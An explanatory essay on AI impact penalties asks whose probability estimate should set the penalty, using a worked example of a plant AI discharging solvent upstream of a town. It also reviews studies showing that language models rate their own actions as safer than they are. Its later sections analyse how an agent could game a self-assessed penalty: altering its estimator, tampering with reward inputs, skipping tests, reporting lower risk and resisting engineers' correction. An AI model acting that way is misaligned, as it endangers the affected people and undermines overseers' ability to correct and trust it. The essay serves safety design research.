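# Whose probabilities count when an AI is penalized for raising a risk

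## Penalizing an AI for changing probabilities

An impact penalty is a term that designers subtract from an AI's objective in proportion to how much its action changes the world compared with a baseline, such as the AI taking no action. AI safety researchers proposed such penalties to guard against side effects, meaning harm an AI does while pursuing its goal because nobody thought to forbid it. Some versions penalize changes in probabilities. If an action raises a town's risk of cancer, the AI is penalized when it chooses the action, whether or not anyone later falls ill because of it. The penalty requires a figure for the risk, which could come from the AI, an outside evaluator, or the frequency of the disease in the world. These figures can differ enough to change whether the AI takes the action.

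### Why penalize impact at all

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, start with goals that look harmless, such as making paperclips, filtering spam from an account, or curing a person's cancer. A weak system will pursue these goals roughly as its designers intended, but a very powerful one could stop the spam by shutting down the internet, or destroy the cancer cells by killing the patient. The usual fix is to add conditions, such as not killing or imprisoning anyone and not making people less happy, but a more powerful system needs a longer list. Armstrong and Levinstein instead require that the AI change very little.

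There is an argument that this shortcut is roughly right. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, divide an AI's reward into a part for the task and a part for everything else in its surroundings. Designers can usually write the first part, since they built the system for that task, but nobody can list everything the second part has to cover. People have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, though, so a large unplanned change is more likely to spoil something than to improve it. A penalty on change can therefore serve as a rough substitute for the missing part.

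Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add that people may agree about impact even when they disagree about value. For example, Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland impactful. They also note that an AI that overestimates its impact loses some usefulness but stays safe, whereas one that underestimates it may not be safe.

A plain impact penalty applies to good changes as well as bad ones. Lindner and colleagues observe that an AI that found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air would therefore have a reason not to use it. Impact penalties are also far from ready for use in the open world. According to *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025), existing impact measures apply only to relatively simple environments such as grid worlds (small artificial worlds made of squares), partly because they require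 a view of the environment's state that an advanced agent would not have.

### The objective and its baseline

Armstrong and Levinstein write the AI's whole objective in one line:

U = u − μR

U is the total that the AI tries to maximize. The small u is its score on the task, R is the size of its impact, and μ (mu) is a scaling factor that sets how heavily impact weighs against the task. The task score is meant to have a ceiling that the AI can easily come close to. Otherwise the AI could accept an enormous impact in exchange for an enormous task score.

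One way to choose μ is to start with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it in steps until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the range of values that make the AI both useful and safe may be narrow or may not exist. The AI might do nothing for a million steps and then become dangerous at the next one, without ever having been safely useful.

The baseline for measuring change is the world in which nobody ever succeeds in switching the AI on. That world must be possible for the comparison to make sense, so in the proposal the activation signal runs along a wire and through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through and the AI runs, and ¬X ("not X") is the event that the signal fails. The designers can make X almost certain without affecting the calculation, because the probability of an outcome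 given ¬X does not depend on how likely ¬X is, as long as ¬X is possible.

Later work mostly uses a baseline in which the AI is running but takes no action. Lindner and colleagues point out that this differs slightly from the earlier baseline, since an AI can influence its surroundings just by being there. Neither baseline is a model of good behaviour. An AI driving a car on a highway will crash it if it does nothing. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) correctly describes the baseline in this literature as a reference point for measuring impact, which is separate from performance.

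### From outcomes to probabilities

The simplest penalty would compare how the world went with the AI to how it would have gone without it. This fails because everything an AI does or doesn't do changes the future in countless small ways that compound. In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob partly for that reason, and Alice wins. The breakfast had a large effect, but it seems wrong to call making it a high-impact act, since many other trivial things could have swung the same election. The penalty should depend on the change one could have predicted beforehand, and predicting under uncertainty means assigning probabilities.

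Lindner and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from an engineering perspective. The baselines in use when they wrote each consisted of a single imagined course of events. In a chaotic environment, that course will differ greatly from the actual one whatever the AI does, and the penalty will push the AI towards doing nothing. They suggest comparing probabilities averaged over all the disturbances that do not come from the AI. In 2021 they knew of no method that did this.

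Slow diseases give a further reason to penalize an AI for raising the probability of harm rather than for the harm itself. Cancers may appear decades after an exposure, and some of the people who fall ill would have done so anyway. A penalty on the probability applies when the AI chooses, but a penalty on the outcome would come too late to affect the decision, and nobody could tell from a single case whether the AI deserved it.

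Armstrong and Levinstein's first concrete measure of impact is

R = max over w of |P(V_w|X) − P(V_w|¬X)|

Here w is a possible world, one complete way things could go, and V_w is the list of values that certain chosen variables take in that world. P(V_w|X) is the probability of those values given that the AI runs, and P(V_w|¬X) is their probability given that it never does. The bars around the difference denote its absolute value, and "max over w" means the largest such difference across all possible worlds.

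The variables can be anything, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io, or the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Armstrong and Levinstein want millions or even billions of them, so that an AI could not gain great power without affecting some. They treat worlds that agree on every variable as the same world, which they call coarse graining. Without this step the comparison would be uninformative, because a world described down to the last atom either contains the running AI or does not, so its probability would be zero either if the AI runs or if it doesn't. They also leave out variables that the AI affects directly just by running, such as its own electricity consumption.

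With that many variables, each particular combination of values has a minute probability, so a rise of a few percentage points in the risk of one disease is spread over a vast number of combinations and barely changes the largest single difference. The maximum is therefore good at catching an AI that forces the world into one particular state, but poor at catching one that slightly changes a single risk. Armstrong and Levinstein allow that "softer" versions of the maximum might work as well. Adding up the differences would detect the small change in risk.

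For a single harm, it is simplest to use one variable, such as whether a given resident develops cancer. The probabilities of illness and no illness sum to one, so one rises by as much as the other falls, and R is the size of the difference between the probability of cancer if the agent acts and its probability under the baseline. Other measures penalize different things. Attainable utility preservation, for instance, penalizes changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. But these measures also need a model of the world to make the predictions.

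### The owner of P

So far we have treated P as if there were only one probability function, but the mathematics doesn't determine which one to use. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) explains, the standard axioms require that probabilities lie between 0 and 1, that an outcome that is certain has probability 1, and that the probability of getting one of several mutually exclusive outcomes is the sum of their probabilities. The axioms let us calculate some probabilities from others, but except in trivial cases they don't supply the ones we start from. For example, they are equally consistent with a cancer risk of 0.012 and one of 0.040.

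An impact penalty is self-assessed when its size comes from the agent's own estimate. In Armstrong and Levinstein's design, P mostly belongs to the AI, which calculates R with its own probability estimator. One variant refers to an idealized estimator with unlimited computing power, but the AI has to guess what that estimator would output, so the number is still the AI's. Naiff and Goel conclude more generally that any real agent will compute its impact from its own imperfect model of the world.

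Armstrong and Levinstein mention in passing that the worse an AI is at predicting an outcome, the closer its probabilities with and without X tend to be. They count this as an advantage because it helps separate small accidental effects from large deliberate ones. But an AI that knows little toxicology may also find that poisoning someone hardly changes its probabilities.

P has three possible owners, which correspond roughly to three concepts that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes: an agent's degree of confidence, the support that evidence gives a claim, and a physical probability that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks.

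**The agent's estimate** is the probability that the AI itself assigns, based on its own model and data. Philosophers of risk call this a subjective probability. Rowe notes in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* that agents with different evidence and prior beliefs can arrive at different subjective probabilities, none of which is the "true" one.

**The evaluator's estimate** is the probability of harm that a person or system other than the agent assigns, based on evidence that can be stated. A careful evaluator tries to find the evidential risk, which is the probability of harm that a given body of evidence supports, whatever anyone believes. Evaluators can get it wrong by misreading or overlooking a study, but others can check the evidence and point out the error.

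**The ideal observer's frequency** is the candidate that depends on no real person's information. An ideal observer is an imagined reasoner who knows all the relevant facts and draws the best possible judgement from them. Objective risk is a probability of harm fixed by facts about the world, and writers on the ethics of risk usually read it as a frequency. Stefánsson explains in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm* that, on this reading, a person's 0.1 risk of a heart attack means that 10% of the people relevantly similar to her have one. Those people are her reference class, but she belongs to many such classes, and their frequencies differ. Stefánsson prefers to define objective risk by the ideal reasoner's degrees of belief.

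Evidential risk and objective risk are easy to run together, and one of Rowe's cases separates them. Beth aims a six-shooter at Adam, who has no idea that she is there. She believes, reasonably, that she has loaded one bullet and left five chambers empty. In fact the bullet is a blank. When she pulls the trigger her evidence supports a probability of one in six that she will kill him, and the objective probability is zero. Beth has not misread her evidence; it was misleading. Had someone shown her the blank, the evidential risk would have dropped to zero with no change at all in the gun. (Armstrong and Levinstein use "evidential" in another sense, for what the news that the AI is running would indicate about the world, as opposed to what running it causes.)

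Moral philosophers have split the word "wrong" in the same three ways. *Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, sets out Derek Parfit's version, in which an act can be wrong relative to the agent's beliefs, the available evidence, or the facts. Parfit thought that people who fail to draw these distinctions may disagree needlessly. The formula for an impact penalty has room for only one P, so its designer has to choose among the three. That choice might not be purely technical if Perry is right, in *Risk, Harm, Interests, and Rights*, that the risk one person imposes on another depends on what someone in that position ought to have known.

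### The solvent example

Suppose an AI controls a chemical plant and considers discharging a solvent into a river upstream of a town. In the baseline, without the discharge, a resident's probability of developing cancer is 0.010. The AI estimates that the discharge would raise this to 0.012. An outside toxicologist, working from evidence she can state, estimates that it would rise to 0.022. Researchers later follow a large cohort of exposed residents for decades and find a cancer frequency of 0.040, which stands in here for the objective risk. The corresponding relative risks (the rate among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people) are 1.2, 2.2 and 4.

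The discharge is worth u = 10 to the AI's task, and μ is 1,000 per unit of probability. Holding the solvent back brings no reward and no penalty, so the AI discharges it if U is above zero.

| Whose probability | Risk with discharge | Probability shift | Penalty (μR) | Net value (U) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent | 0.012 | 0.002 | 2 | +8 |
| Outside toxicologist | 0.022 | 0.012 | 12 | −2 |
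| Cohort followed for decades | 0.040 | 0.030 | 30 | −20 |

The discharge passes under the formula on the agent's estimate and fails on the other two. In a town of 10,000 people, the three shifts amount to 20, 120 and 300 additional cancer cases.

The formula rejects the discharge if the probability shift exceeds u/μ = 0.010, which corresponds to a risk of 0.020 with the discharge. The toxicologist's estimate gives the better decision here, but it is only just above that threshold. If she had estimated 0.019, the formula would have approved the discharge with a net value of +1, although the risk later observed in the cohort would still have been 0.040.

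A large enough μ would block the discharge, but it would not separate the estimates that are too low from the accurate ones, because it multiplies all of them by the same factor. With μ above 5,000, the formula blocks the discharge even on the agent's estimate. It also blocks every other action of equal task value for which the agent estimates a shift of 0.002, including those where 0.002 is accurate. With μ below about 333, the formula approves the discharge on all three probabilities.

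In Lindner and colleagues' chemical plant example, the AI is penalized for the mass of waste it releases, so it may choose a reaction that yields a small amount of toxic waste over one that yields a larger amount of something harmless. That penalty fails because it measures the wrong thing. In the solvent example, the penalty measures the right thing, a resident's risk of cancer, but the AI still poisons the river.

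The example assumes the order of the three numbers. An agent's estimate need not be the lowest, and Beth's belief about her revolver was higher than the objective risk. If the first and last figures were swapped, so that the agent estimated 0.040 and the cohort's frequency later turned out to be 0.012, the agent would compute a net value of −20 and hold the solvent back. The plant would then give up 10 units of task value to avoid a shift that carries a penalty of 2 at the cohort's frequency.

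## Using the agent's own estimate of the risk

In the solvent example, the AI estimated a resident's risk of cancer at 0.012, incurred a penalty of 2 and discharged the solvent. Most proposed impact penalties would also use the agent's own estimate in practice, including some whose formulas refer to something better.

### An ideal estimator that the AI has to guess

One of Armstrong and Levinstein's measures of impact appeals to an idealized reasoner. They motivate it with a resident of nineteenth-century London who left no trace in any surviving record. If nobody today could tell from the evidence whether this person existed, the person very likely had little impact. An AI would likewise have little impact if an ideal reasoner, with access to the state of the world fifty years later, could not tell whether the AI had ever run. The penalty is

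R = E′(|P(g|X, b) − P(g|¬X, b)|)

Here g is a possible future event, and b is background information from before anyone tried to switch the AI on. P is the ideal reasoner's probability estimator, and P′ is the bounded one the AI actually has. E′ is an average, taken with P′, over the outputs the AI thinks P might give. P is close to an ideal observer, but the AI can't run it. If P′ contains little information about toxicology, the AI's guesses about P's output for a toxic solvent will reflect little toxicology.

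The designers don't have to measure their chosen variables either, because the variables only determine which possible worlds count as the same. The AI then makes its best estimate of R. Armstrong and Levinstein list as a known issue that R is "a penalty function that the AI itself calculates". They worry about an AI that modifies P′, but an unmodified P′ can also be wrong.

### Attainable utility preservation

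Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure impact by how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. A factory robot that breaks an expensive machine makes many goals harder to reach, probably including whatever its designers wanted and forgot to specify. In their method, attainable utility preservation, the designers supply a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. The penalty for taking action a in situation s is

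Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, a₀)|

The action a₀ means doing nothing. Q_i(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect on auxiliary goal i if it takes action a now and then pursues goal i as well as it can, with later rewards counting for less. The Σ adds up the differences over all the auxiliary goals. The agent maximizes its task reward minus λ (lambda) times the penalty, so λ has the same role as μ. The 2019 version also divides the penalty by the sum of the Q_i(s, a₀), so that the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter.

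The agent's probabilities enter the penalty through expected reward, which is the average of possible rewards weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that one auxiliary goal in the solvent example gives a reward of 1 if a resident never develops cancer and 0 if she does, with no discount for delay. Q_i is then the highest probability of her staying free of cancer that the AI could achieve. The AI estimates this probability at 0.990 if it does nothing and 0.988 if it discharges the solvent. The difference is 0.002, the same as the earlier probability shift, but this match depends on the AI having no other way to affect her risk. If it could filter the river the next morning, Q_i after the discharge would return to about 0.990 and the penalty would almost vanish, even if the AI never did the filtering.

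Turner and colleagues ran into a related problem in one of their gridworlds, where the agent shuts down unless it disables its off-switch within the first two steps. For an auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, with their default discount factor of 0.996 per step, disabling the switch now has a value of 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Doing nothing now has a value of 249, because an agent pursuing that goal would disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is therefore 1, although a comparison with actually shutting down would give 250. An agent that learned from experience alone disabled the switch at the default λ. Another agent used the same learned Q-values but also looked nine steps ahead, assuming that it would do nothing after its first action, and it left the switch alone. Looking ahead required a perfect model of the gridworld, and nobody has a perfect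 model of how a solvent behaves in a river.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes relative reachability, an older penalty for making states of the world harder to reach. Without discounting, a state's reachability is the highest probability the agent could have of ever getting there. The penalty is the average drop in reachability over all states, compared with the baseline, so it averages shifts in probability but counts only the losses. Calculating it requires the probability of every transition between states, which outside a gridworld the agent would have to take from its own model.

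### Optimal values and learned values

The Q-values in the definition of attainable utility preservation differ from the ones an agent uses. In the definition, Q_i is the optimal value, meaning the true expected reward of the best possible behaviour. An agent doesn't know this value at the start, so it begins with a guess. After every step, it moves the guess slightly towards the reward it just received plus its current estimate of the most reward that can follow.

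In an appendix, Turner and colleagues bound the gap between the penalty computed from learned values and the one computed from optimal values. The gap is at most the sum, over all auxiliary goals, of the error in Q_i for the action plus the error in Q_i for doing nothing. With their default of 30 auxiliary goals and an error of up to 0.01 in each value, the penalty (before scaling) could be off by as much as 0.6. They also prove that the gap closes as learning continues, under the standard assumption that the agent keeps exploring without limit. An AI running a chemical plant couldn't meet this condition, because it would have to discharge the solvent over and over and wait decades each time for the cancers to appear.

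Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried the method in SafeLife, a game where cells live and die by simple rules and there are billions of possible states. Their formula contains the optimal Q-values, but they note that in practice the learned Q_i is "a stand-in" for them. The agent explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a small neural network turned its observations into a single auxiliary goal. The agent learned Q-values for that goal over the next million steps. The researchers then froze those values and trained the agent on its task with the penalty in place.

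Turner and colleagues scored side effects separately, by comparing the final pattern of green cells with the pattern that would have formed without the agent. This is possible in a game because anyone can rerun it without the agent. On the four tasks, the penalized agent caused about 28%, 39%, 63% and 75% of the side effects of a similar agent without a penalty. Worse estimates seemed to make the penalty less protective. Auxiliary goals with more dimensions were harder to learn, and the agents that used them mostly caused more side effects. Turner and colleagues suggest that this was probably because those agents had learned the Q-values badly.

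These results are fairly encouraging for using the agent's own estimate, since rough values learned early in training prevented most of the damage on two of the tasks. But the agent can learn from the damage in SafeLife because it appears within the game, while the cancers in the solvent example would appear long after training had ended, too late for the agent to learn from them.

Some recent penalties still depend on the agent's experience. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, built gridworlds containing vats that an agent can smash to take a shortcut. Their agent learns Q-values under random rewards and is penalized for side effects computed from those values. In the simplest world, 99.5% of the vats survived with the penalty and 3.8% without it. When a person was trapped in the vat, the penalty also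 cut the rescue rate from 98.7% to 0.3%, and Tong and colleagues needed a separate empathy term to restore it. That term works because the agent can fall into a vat itself and learn how bad it is to be trapped. A plant controller couldn't learn how bad cancer is this way, because it can't get cancer.

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a penalty closer to the one in the solvent example. It subtracts a fixed multiple of an action's harm rate from the action's outcome. Harm is measured relative to a reference action, which for a patient considering surgery might be a less invasive treatment. Someone still has to estimate the harm rate, because no doctor sees the same patient both with and without the operation. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of Turner's penalty but replaces the Q-values with scores from overseers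 outside the agent, partly to avoid having to compute optimal Q-values.

### The case for the agent's estimate

The agent's estimate is available when the agent has to choose. At every step, attainable utility preservation compares actions with doing nothing, and the SafeLife agents trained for millions of steps. No toxicologist could supply figures that fast, and the cohort's frequency isn't known until decades after the choice.

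It is also hard to see how a penalty could guide the agent without relying on its estimate at some point. A penalty prevents harm by changing what the agent chooses, and the agent can only choose using the information it has. Suppose the designers announce that they will penalize the AI according to the frequency eventually observed in the cohort. The AI has to predict that frequency, and its prediction is 0.012, so it discharges the solvent as before, and the larger penalty comes decades later. The AI is in the same position when it uses P′ to guess the output of P. This argument doesn't apply if someone else computes the penalty and gives the AI the number before it acts, because the AI then doesn't have to predict anything.

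The agent may also know things about its action that nobody else knows. Suppose the toxicologist relies on the amount of solvent in the plant's permit and estimates a risk of 0.019, which gives the discharge a net value of +1, so it is approved under the formula. A flow meter that only the AI reads shows that the discharge would be twice the permitted amount. If the rise in risk is proportional to the dose, the probability shift is 0.018 instead of 0.009. The penalty is then 18 and the net value is −8, so the AI holds the solvent back if it uses its own estimate. Overman and Bayati, who prefer outside overseers, acknowledge that no single overseer may fully understand the agent's capabilities or intentions.

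Even if Rowe is right that a risk in someone's mind harms nobody, the agent's estimate of the risk can still stop it from opening the valve. The estimate doesn't have to be a fact about the resident to have this effect.

### Ignorance lowers the penalty

The flow meter case supports using the agent's estimate because the AI knows more than the toxicologist. In the original example the AI knows less, so it receives a smaller penalty for the discharge. This can happen even when the AI is careful and honest.

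Suppose the AI has fifteen solvents. It knows that one of them raises a resident's risk of cancer by 0.030 and the other fourteen do nothing, but it can't tell which is the dangerous one. It therefore estimates that each solvent raises the risk by 0.030/15 = 0.002, the same as in the original example, and this estimate is correct given what it knows. Each discharge is worth 10 and carries a penalty of 2, so the AI discharges all fifteen. An AI that could identify the dangerous solvent would discharge only the other fourteen.

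| | AI that can't tell the solvents apart | AI that can |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty for the dangerous solvent | 2 | 30 (so the AI holds it back) |
| Penalty for each harmless solvent | 2 | 0 |
| Solvents discharged | 15 | 14 |
| Total penalty paid | 30 | 0 |
| Total net value | 120 | 140 |

The total penalty of 30 is exactly what using the dangerous solvent should incur on its own. So ignorance doesn't necessarily reduce the AI's total penalty. It spreads the penalty over the harmless actions as well, leaving too little on the harmful one to deter the AI. The AI even has a reason to learn more, because with better information it would reach 140 instead of 120. But if it can't learn more, the penalty will not protect the town.

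The effect depends on how rare the danger is. If one solvent in two were dangerous, the AI would estimate a shift of 0.015 for each and hold both back. It would start holding solvents back at one in three, where the estimated shift reaches the threshold of 0.010. With these numbers, ignorance makes the AI too cautious about common dangers and too permissive about rare ones.

An AI that underestimates the proportion of dangerous solvents can do worse, and its total penalty will also be too low. If it believes that one solvent in a thousand is dangerous, its penalty will be 0.03 per discharge, or 0.45 for all fifteen discharges. If its model doesn't connect solvents with cancer at all, it will assign the same probability of cancer with the discharge as without it, and its penalty will be zero.

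Lack of experience can also push the penalty up. Suppose an agent's Q-values all start at zero. Before it has learned anything, every difference between an action and doing nothing is zero, so no action is penalized. Once it has done nothing often enough to learn that this is worth 0.9 on some auxiliary goal, an action it has never tried still has a value of zero and so carries a penalty of 0.9. The direction of the error depends on what the designers have the agent assume where it lacks experience, so they have some control over it.

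Armstrong and Levinstein's measure with the ideal estimator removes part of the problem. Suppose the AI thinks it equally likely that the solvent raises the risk by 0.020 and that it lowers the risk by 0.010, perhaps by breaking down another pollutant. The plain measure averages the two shifts before taking the size, which gives 0.005, a penalty of 5 and a net value of +5. With the ideal estimator, the AI averages the sizes of the two shifts, which gives 0.015, a penalty of 15 and a net value of −5, so it holds the solvent back. The two measures differ only when the AI is unsure whether the effect is good or bad. For the fifteen solvents, where the AI is unsure only between harm and no effect, both give 0.002.

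The argument from ignorance also applies to other estimates. A toxicologist who had never heard of the solvent would probably give a low figure too, but others could check the evidence she states, whereas a learned Q-value comes without stated evidence.

### How well language models rate their own actions

The experiments with Q-values used small agents in games. Many current agents run on large language models, and the simplest way to get a risk estimate from such an agent is to ask it for one. Developers already do something similar when they have a coding agent review its own changes, or have an assistant with tools decide whether its next action is safe.

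In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether models rate an action differently when it appears to be their own. They used ten models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and four main datasets, two of coding tasks and two of tasks with tools such as email. The models rated how correct or how risky an action was from 0 to 10. In the neutral format, the model saw the action in a new conversation, as part of the user's message. In the second format, it produced the action and rated it in the same reply. In the third, the action appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. The action was the same in each format, so its quality could not explain a difference in the ratings.

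In one of the two coding datasets, the models rated how correct a patch (a change to the code) was, and the researchers checked these ratings against the tests that come with each problem. They report the result as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A model that guesses scores 0.5, and one that always rates correct patches above incorrect ones scores 1.

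| How the model saw its own patch | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| In a new conversation, from the user | 0.99 |
| In the reply that also contained the rating | 0.89 |
| As its own earlier reply | 0.92 |

The model misordered about 1 pair in 100 in the new conversation, 11 in 100 when it rated the patch in the same reply, and 8 in 100 when the patch was its own earlier reply. When a model rated another model's patches in the last two formats, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. A developer who tested a self-monitoring agent only on other models' work would therefore miss this drop in accuracy.

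The errors mostly favored the model's own work. Ratings of incorrect patches rose more than ratings of correct ones, so the bias was greatest where a low rating mattered most. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the patch appeared to be its own. In some tool-use tasks, a model rated the risk of an action at 9 or 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the action appeared to be its own. Khullar and colleagues found such reversals five to ten times as often as the opposite reversal.

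Telling a model who wrote the patch made little difference. Average ratings of the same insecure patches mostly stayed within half a point of each other whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or no author. The bias appeared when the conversation implied that the model had written the patch, and it was strongest when the model really had. Letting one model reason more before it rated security risks didn't consistently reduce the bias.

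AUROC measures only whether the ratings are in the right order, but an impact penalty also depends on their size. A model that put every risk at a tenth of its true value could still score 0.99, and its penalty would be a tenth of the proper size. The designers could correct that by making μ ten times as large, but this would not correct the drop from 0.99 to 0.89, because a larger μ leaves the order of the ratings unchanged.

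It is uncertain how far the study's results apply to an impact penalty. The models rated actions they had already written, but an agent under a penalty has to rate an action before choosing it. An agent that drafts a plan and then assesses it in the same conversation is close to what Khullar and colleagues tested, but one that compares options before committing to any may be less biased. The study also used short, simple tasks and did not test long conversations with many steps. Its models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. This particular bias is also easy to remedy by having the same model rate the action in a new conversation. Whether that rating still counts as the agent's own estimate is partly a matter of definition, because the fresh copy has the same training but may lack what the agent learned while working on the task.

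*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared four small open-weight models' questionnaire answers about their willingness to take risks with their play in two gambling-like games. The researchers changed each model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it answered or played. Directions built from descriptions of personality or attitudes to risk clearly changed the answers in 31 of 40 tests and the play in none of 40. Directions built from the model's own choices clearly changed the play in all 16 tests but had only weak and inconsistent effects on the answers. By combining two directions with opposite signs, the researchers could make a model report more willingness to take risks while taking fewer, or the reverse, in 69% to 89% of attempts.

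These interventions show that a model's reports can differ from its behaviour, but not how often this happens without intervention. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) provide weaker evidence from agents that were not interfered with. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, pairs of agents, all running on one model, made risky choices together and then divided the credit or blame. The agents claimed slightly more credit for successes than blame for failures. People who favoured themselves in this way also tended to give less weight to their partner's interests when choosing. This link was weaker among the agents, and it disappeared once the researchers allowed for how far apart the partners' choices were. Okada and colleagues caution against relying on agents' self-reports for oversight. Neither study asked a model for the probability that a particular action would harm someone, which is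 needed to calculate a self-assessed penalty.

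## How a penalty on self-assessed risk can be gamed

Under a self-assessed penalty, an agent gains whenever its estimate of the risk falls, even if the risk stays the same. The agent might change the estimator, avoid evidence that could raise the estimate, pick the plan whose risk it has underestimated most, or report a lower number than it believes. This gaming is intentional if the agent acts because the estimate will fall while the risk will not. But intent is seldom necessary, and an honest agent can also act on an estimate that is too low.

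### Changing the estimator

An AI that can rewrite its own code might change P′, the estimator it uses to calculate R in Armstrong and Levinstein's design. Suppose P′ gives the toxicologist's figure of 0.022, so the penalty of 12 makes the AI hold the solvent back. If the AI changed P′ to give the baseline risk of 0.010 for every solvent, the penalty would be zero and each discharge would bring in 10.

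Armstrong and Levinstein reply that an AI committed to low impact will want its future versions to have low impact too, so it will leave P′ alone. In the solvent example, the AI would use its current P′ to judge the plan to alter P′. According to that P′, the altered AI will discharge the solvent and raise the risk to 0.022. The whole plan therefore carries a penalty of 12 and is worth −2, so the AI has no reason to carry it out.

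Armstrong and Levinstein add that this argument "does not feel fully reassuring", because it depends on how the code defines P′. If P′ is defined as whatever a particular component outputs, the AI can alter the component and its new output will still count as P′. Some of the estimating may also happen outside P′, for example in the software that prepares its inputs. If that software dropped the toxicology data, P′ would be intact but its estimates would be lower. A more general problem is that R is not a utility function (a fixed score for each outcome), and they expect an agent to try to change any goal that isn't one.

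Naiff and Goel compare the problem to reward tampering. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) use this term for cases where an agent inappropriately influences the process that produces its reward. In one of their gridworlds, an agent is supposed to gather diamonds, but it can walk over two tiles that switch the rewards for diamonds and rocks between +1 and −1. An agent that maximizes the reward it receives will set both to +1 and gather rocks as well as diamonds. In another gridworld, the agent can cover part of its own view with fake diamonds, which changes the reward function's input but not the function itself. An AI with a self-assessed penalty could likewise change P′ or its inputs, such as the flow meter readings or the records of who fell ill.

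Everitt and colleagues' main remedy for a changeable reward function is to have the agent evaluate every possible future with the reward function it has now. This resembles Armstrong and Levinstein's reply, but Everitt and colleagues work out when it holds. They apply the same idea to agents whose reward depends on a predictive model. An agent that considers how a new model would change its later choices may have a reason to preserve the model it has. An agent that plans as if its present model will guide all its later choices has no reason to preserve or change that model. Both results assume that the reward function is fixed and that the model has no direct effect on the outside world. The second assumption would fail if a regulator inspected P′ and licensed plants whose models gave low risks.

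Preserving the model can also interfere with correcting it. Suppose P′ gives 0.012 and the engineers want to install a better version that gives 0.022. By its present estimate, the AI gains 8 from the discharge, and it would lose that gain after the correction. An agent of the first design therefore has a reason to resist the engineers. An agent of the second design doesn't resist, but it doesn't protect its model from accidents either. Everitt and colleagues think the choice between the designs depends on whether protection or correction matters more.

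Naiff and Goel argue that an agent has a stronger incentive to tamper with its world model than with its reward. A tampered reward is useless to an agent that wants actual paperclips, but a lower impact estimate removes an obstacle to making them. But an agent that corrupts its world model will also plan badly. Everitt and colleagues describe a similar restraint on agents that share their observations with the reward function, because such agents need those observations to be informative. The restraint disappears when the reward function has its own observations. By the same reasoning, the agent would lose less by corrupting a separate estimator used only to compute the penalty.

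To tamper deliberately, an agent has to work out that changing P′ would lower the penalty. But tampering could also arise through trial and error. If a change to the input software happened to lower the penalty during training, the training would reinforce the behaviour that caused the change. Everitt and colleagues remark that competence often comes before comprehension, and they leave open whether tampering requires advanced causal reasoning.

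### Avoiding evidence

An agent can also keep its estimate low without tampering with the estimator, by avoiding information. Suppose the AI estimates the risk with the discharge at 0.018, against a baseline of 0.010. A free laboratory test would show whether the solvent is dangerous. The AI thinks there is a 0.1 probability that the test will raise its estimate to 0.09, and a 0.9 probability that the test will lower it to 0.01. Its expected estimate after the test is therefore 0.1 × 0.09 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.018, which must equal its current estimate if its probabilities are consistent.

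One possible rule forbids any action with an estimated risk above 0.02 and imposes no other penalty. If the AI skips the test, its estimate is under the limit, so it discharges the solvent and gains 10. If it runs the test, it has a 0.9 probability of being allowed to discharge, so its expected gain is 0.9 × 10 = 9. It therefore does better by skipping the test.

Suppose the linear penalty, with μ = 1,000, replaces the limit. Without the test, the shift is 0.008 and the penalty is 8, so the discharge is worth 2. With the test, the AI would hold the solvent back after a bad result and get 0, and would discharge it without penalty after a good result and get 10. It expects 9 from testing, so it does the test.

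| | Limit at 0.02 | Linear penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected value without the test | 10 | 2 |
| Expected value with the test | 9 | 9 |
| What the AI does | Skips the test | Does the test |

The AI has the same beliefs and the same test available in both cases, so the shape of the penalty determines whether it looks for evidence. With the limit, an estimate of 0.018 is as good for the AI as one of 0.010, and the only difference new evidence can make is to push the estimate over the limit. With the linear penalty, every reduction in the estimate down to 0.010 lowers the penalty, while a very bad test result leaves the AI no worse off than a moderately bad one, because it can always hold the solvent back.

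The AI gains only 1 unit by skipping the test, but in a town of 10,000 people the untested discharge causes an expected 80 additional cancer cases, while the tested one causes none. Designers who wanted to keep the limit could require the test or add a reward of slightly more than 1 unit for doing it.

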